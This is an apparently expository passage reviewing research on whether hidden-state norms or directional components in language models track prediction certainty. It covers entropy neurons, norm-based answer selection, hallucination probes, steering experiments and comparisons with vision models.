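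Entropy neurons may do more than regulate confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) looks at cases where a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Knocking out entropy neurons switched the model from relying on one to relying on the other more often than knocking out random neurons did. Their effect on the final answer may therefore be larger than their small direct effect on the logits suggests. The largest model in Stolfo and colleagues' tests has 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much these findings apply to the strongest current models.

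### The directions that the output layer barely reads

In the worked example, the unembedding ignores part of the state completely, but the separation is less clean in real models. Xu ranked the directions of the final state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them and examined the bottom 5% in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the state's component in these directions with its average and compared the result with random changes of the same length. Xu kept the normalization divisor fixed, so this test measured only the direct effect on the logits.

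The changes moved the logits less than random changes did but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. A different token became the most probable in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

According to Xu, a prediction depends on small differences between a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" may be likely, and a change that barely moves the other tens of thousands of logits can still decide between them. The weakly amplified directions carry a large share of such differences. Adding length in these directions therefore doesn't only adjust confidence, although a neuron that writes to only a few of them could still come close to adjusting confidence alone.

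The part of the state that the unembedding barely amplifies can also be large. After normalization, the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least held 24% of the state's squared norm on average in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. The worked example with a norm of 5, where the ignored part holds 64%, is therefore not extreme. The measured shares are averages, though, and the norm could only track confidence through this part if the part's size varied between inputs.

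### The whole state and one direction

In a language model, "magnitude means certainty" can mean either that the norm of the whole hidden state tracks certainty, or that the size of the state's component along a particular direction tracks it. That direction might, for example, be learned from true and false answers.

Like a logit, the component's size is the norm of the state times a cosine, so one of the two claims can be true when the other is false. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. When researchers told models not to think about a concept, the cosine with that concept's direction in later layers was still higher than with no instruction, but the norm fell, which brought the component back towards its usual size. The experiment tested concepts rather than confidence, but it shows why a test of certainty should report both the norm and the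 cosine.

### Tests of the whole norm

The main direct test is *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which studied open models that write out their reasoning. It compared hidden-state norms in the last quarter of the layers with the entropy of the model's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64, 0.63 and 0.67 in three Qwen3 models and 0.52 in a Llama model. In all four, larger norms tended to accompany *less* certain predictions, whereas in vision a large norm is usually read as a sign of confidence.

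Zhang and colleagues interpret the norm as a measure of how intensively the model is reasoning. They argue in part that a hidden state is roughly a sum of nearly perpendicular patterns, so its squared norm is about the sum of their squared strengths. This also explains why the norm of the whole state is a poor signal of certainty, because any additional pattern increases the norm, whether it relates to a clear answer or to competing alternatives.

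They also compare this with how cross-entropy lengthens the feature vectors of familiar pictures. They argue that important tokens in a language model need clearly separated logits and so get longer states. The final normalization undermines this argument, because lengthening the whole state doesn't separate the logits. Their own correlations also count against it, since high entropy means that the leading tokens are poorly separated.

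Next, they multiplied some hidden states in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1 and measured accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when no states were shrunk. Shrinking 5% of the states at random lowered accuracy to 75.6%, and shrinking 5% chosen for their high norms lowered it to 45.0%. Shrinking high-norm states did more damage than shrinking random ones in nearly all their comparisons.

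The long states therefore matter for getting answers right, but the experiment measured accuracy, not confidence, so it doesn't show that they are a sign of certainty. Shrinking a state to a tenth of its length partway through the model also makes everything that later layers add count for ten times as much relative to it. Shrinking the state after the last layer would have no effect on the prediction.

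They use a selection method, which is the closest they come to testing whether a high norm indicates a correct answer. The model answers each question eight times, and the method keeps the answer with the highest norm score. The table gives the percent accuracy of this method and the baseline.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, baseline | Qwen3-4B, highest norm | Llama-8B, baseline | Llama-8B, highest norm |
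|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 60.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 84.8 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 74.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.1 | 44.3 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 28.8 | 26.8 | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 68.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.4 |

Selecting by norm helped on reasoning problems and slightly hurt on factual and medical questions, where a warning about made-up answers would be most useful. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Selecting by the model's token probabilities worked better than selecting by norm on some benchmarks, including BBH, and worse on others.

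The paper also defines the score in two ways. The main text sums the norms over all tokens and most layers, so an answer with 2,000 tokens would get about twice the score of one with 1,000. The appendix uses only peaks in the norm near the end of the answer, and reports that several versions perform about equally well. Without a comparison that picks the longest answer, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from the norm. Length also partly explains why the total norm was larger on harder benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues say that the norm measures deliberation, not factual correctness.

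Two other papers study the norm as a way to detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the source text doesn't support. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports that the norm tends to grow steadily from layer to layer for faithful answers and often levels off early for hallucinated ones. This finding concerns how the norm grows more than its final size, and the detector combines it with many other signals, so its success can't be credited to the norm. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) compared classifiers given only the norm, only the direction or the full vector. It then used vectors scaled to length 1 for all its main detection results, which suggests that discarding the norm did little harm.

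### Tests of one direction

The second claim has more support. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states from labelled answers. Its score comes from the dot product of a hidden state and one learned weight vector, so it depends on the size of the state's component along that vector. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses such a score as a continuous measure of how likely a passage is to contradict its source. The probe reads normalized states, so the score reflects the angle and not the original norm.

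*In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (2024) describes a related method that compares the hidden state of the question's subject with the whole vocabulary and checks whether the answer's token ranks among the top 50. Answers that passed this check were more often correct. The check doesn't depend on the state's norm, because rescaling the state doesn't change the ranking.

It is less clear whether these internal signals add information beyond the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to a strong baseline built from all the available output signals. This raised the AUROC for detecting errors by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model with more than 410 million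 parameters. The probes' advantage was that they worked before the model had written any of its answer.

A probe may also respond to how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted from hidden states whether an answer would be right, and compared this with a baseline that used answer length and token probabilities. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do. This is better evidence of a signal about the answer itself, though it concerns patterns in the hidden state, not its norm.

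### Changing the size of a component

If a component's size controls certainty, changing that size should change the model's confidence and perhaps its accuracy. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model generates text.

Steering experiments need a careful control because, with final normalization, even a meaningless vector can make a model less confident. Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the state, half as long, and reaches the final normalization unchanged. The total norm grows by a factor of 1.118, which cuts a logit gap of 5 to 4.5 and a two-way probability from 0.993 to 0.989. A vector as long as the state itself would cut the probability to 0.972.

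*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) identifies a direction related to how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. It adds this direction in amounts set as a fraction of the average norm and measures how the model's stated certainty changes with the amount. As a control, it compares this with the change for random directions. The paper draws no causal conclusion from the result.

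Correcting mistakes this way is harder still. In *Detection Without Correction*, steering along the probe's hallucination direction corrected none of the errors in any of the seven models tested. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. It measures a neuron's contribution as the neuron's activation times the length of its output vector, divided by the norm of the whole layer's output, so this measure also depends on relative size. A direction that correlates with errors may be only a by-product of whatever causes them.

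Confidence and correctness also need separate tests. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) builds its steering vectors by contrasting high-confidence and low-confidence answers that were all correct, so the vectors don't merely separate right answers from wrong ones. The strongest result from changing a component's size still comes from the entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, where increasing the size makes the model less certain.

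### Which conditions carry over from vision

| Condition behind the vision results | Does it hold in language models? |
|---|---|
| A longer vector produces larger logits | No, because normalization removes the length of the final state |
| Softmax turns large logits into probabilities near 1 | Yes |
| The loss doesn't depend on the vector's length | Yes for the final state, whose gradient is perpendicular to it, as under a cosine loss |
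| Entries are zero when a learned pattern is missing | No, because hidden states have positive and negative entries |
| One vector summarizes the whole input | No, because each token has its own state |
| A confident prediction is about the answer itself | Only partly, because the model predicts the next token and not whether a statement is true |

The similarity to cosine losses doesn't guarantee that a large norm means certainty in a language model, even though some of the most useful norms in vision came from networks whose loss didn't depend on them. The arithmetic of the worked example also applies to a cosine classifier, where extra length at right angles to every class weight vector lowers all the cosines. Yet clear pictures tended to get longer vectors in those vision networks, while longer states went with uncertainty in Zhang and colleagues' language models. The difference must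 come from what each kind of network learns to store in the vector, which the loss alone doesn't determine.

Combining the norms of an answer's many states into one score is also difficult. Summing them gives longer answers higher scores, and averaging them can give too much weight to a few tokens with unusually large norms, much like the high-norm background patches in vision transformers. In GPT-2, for example, the norm of the first token's state is nearly ten times as large as those of the other tokens.

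The results on logits are more likely to transfer to language models than those on feature norms, because language models don't normalize their logits before softmax. Temperature scaling works on these logits in the same way, and the p-norm score from image classifiers could be computed for each token. A fair test of the hidden-state norm would use pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, similar in length, and check whether the norm separates them better than the token probabilities do.
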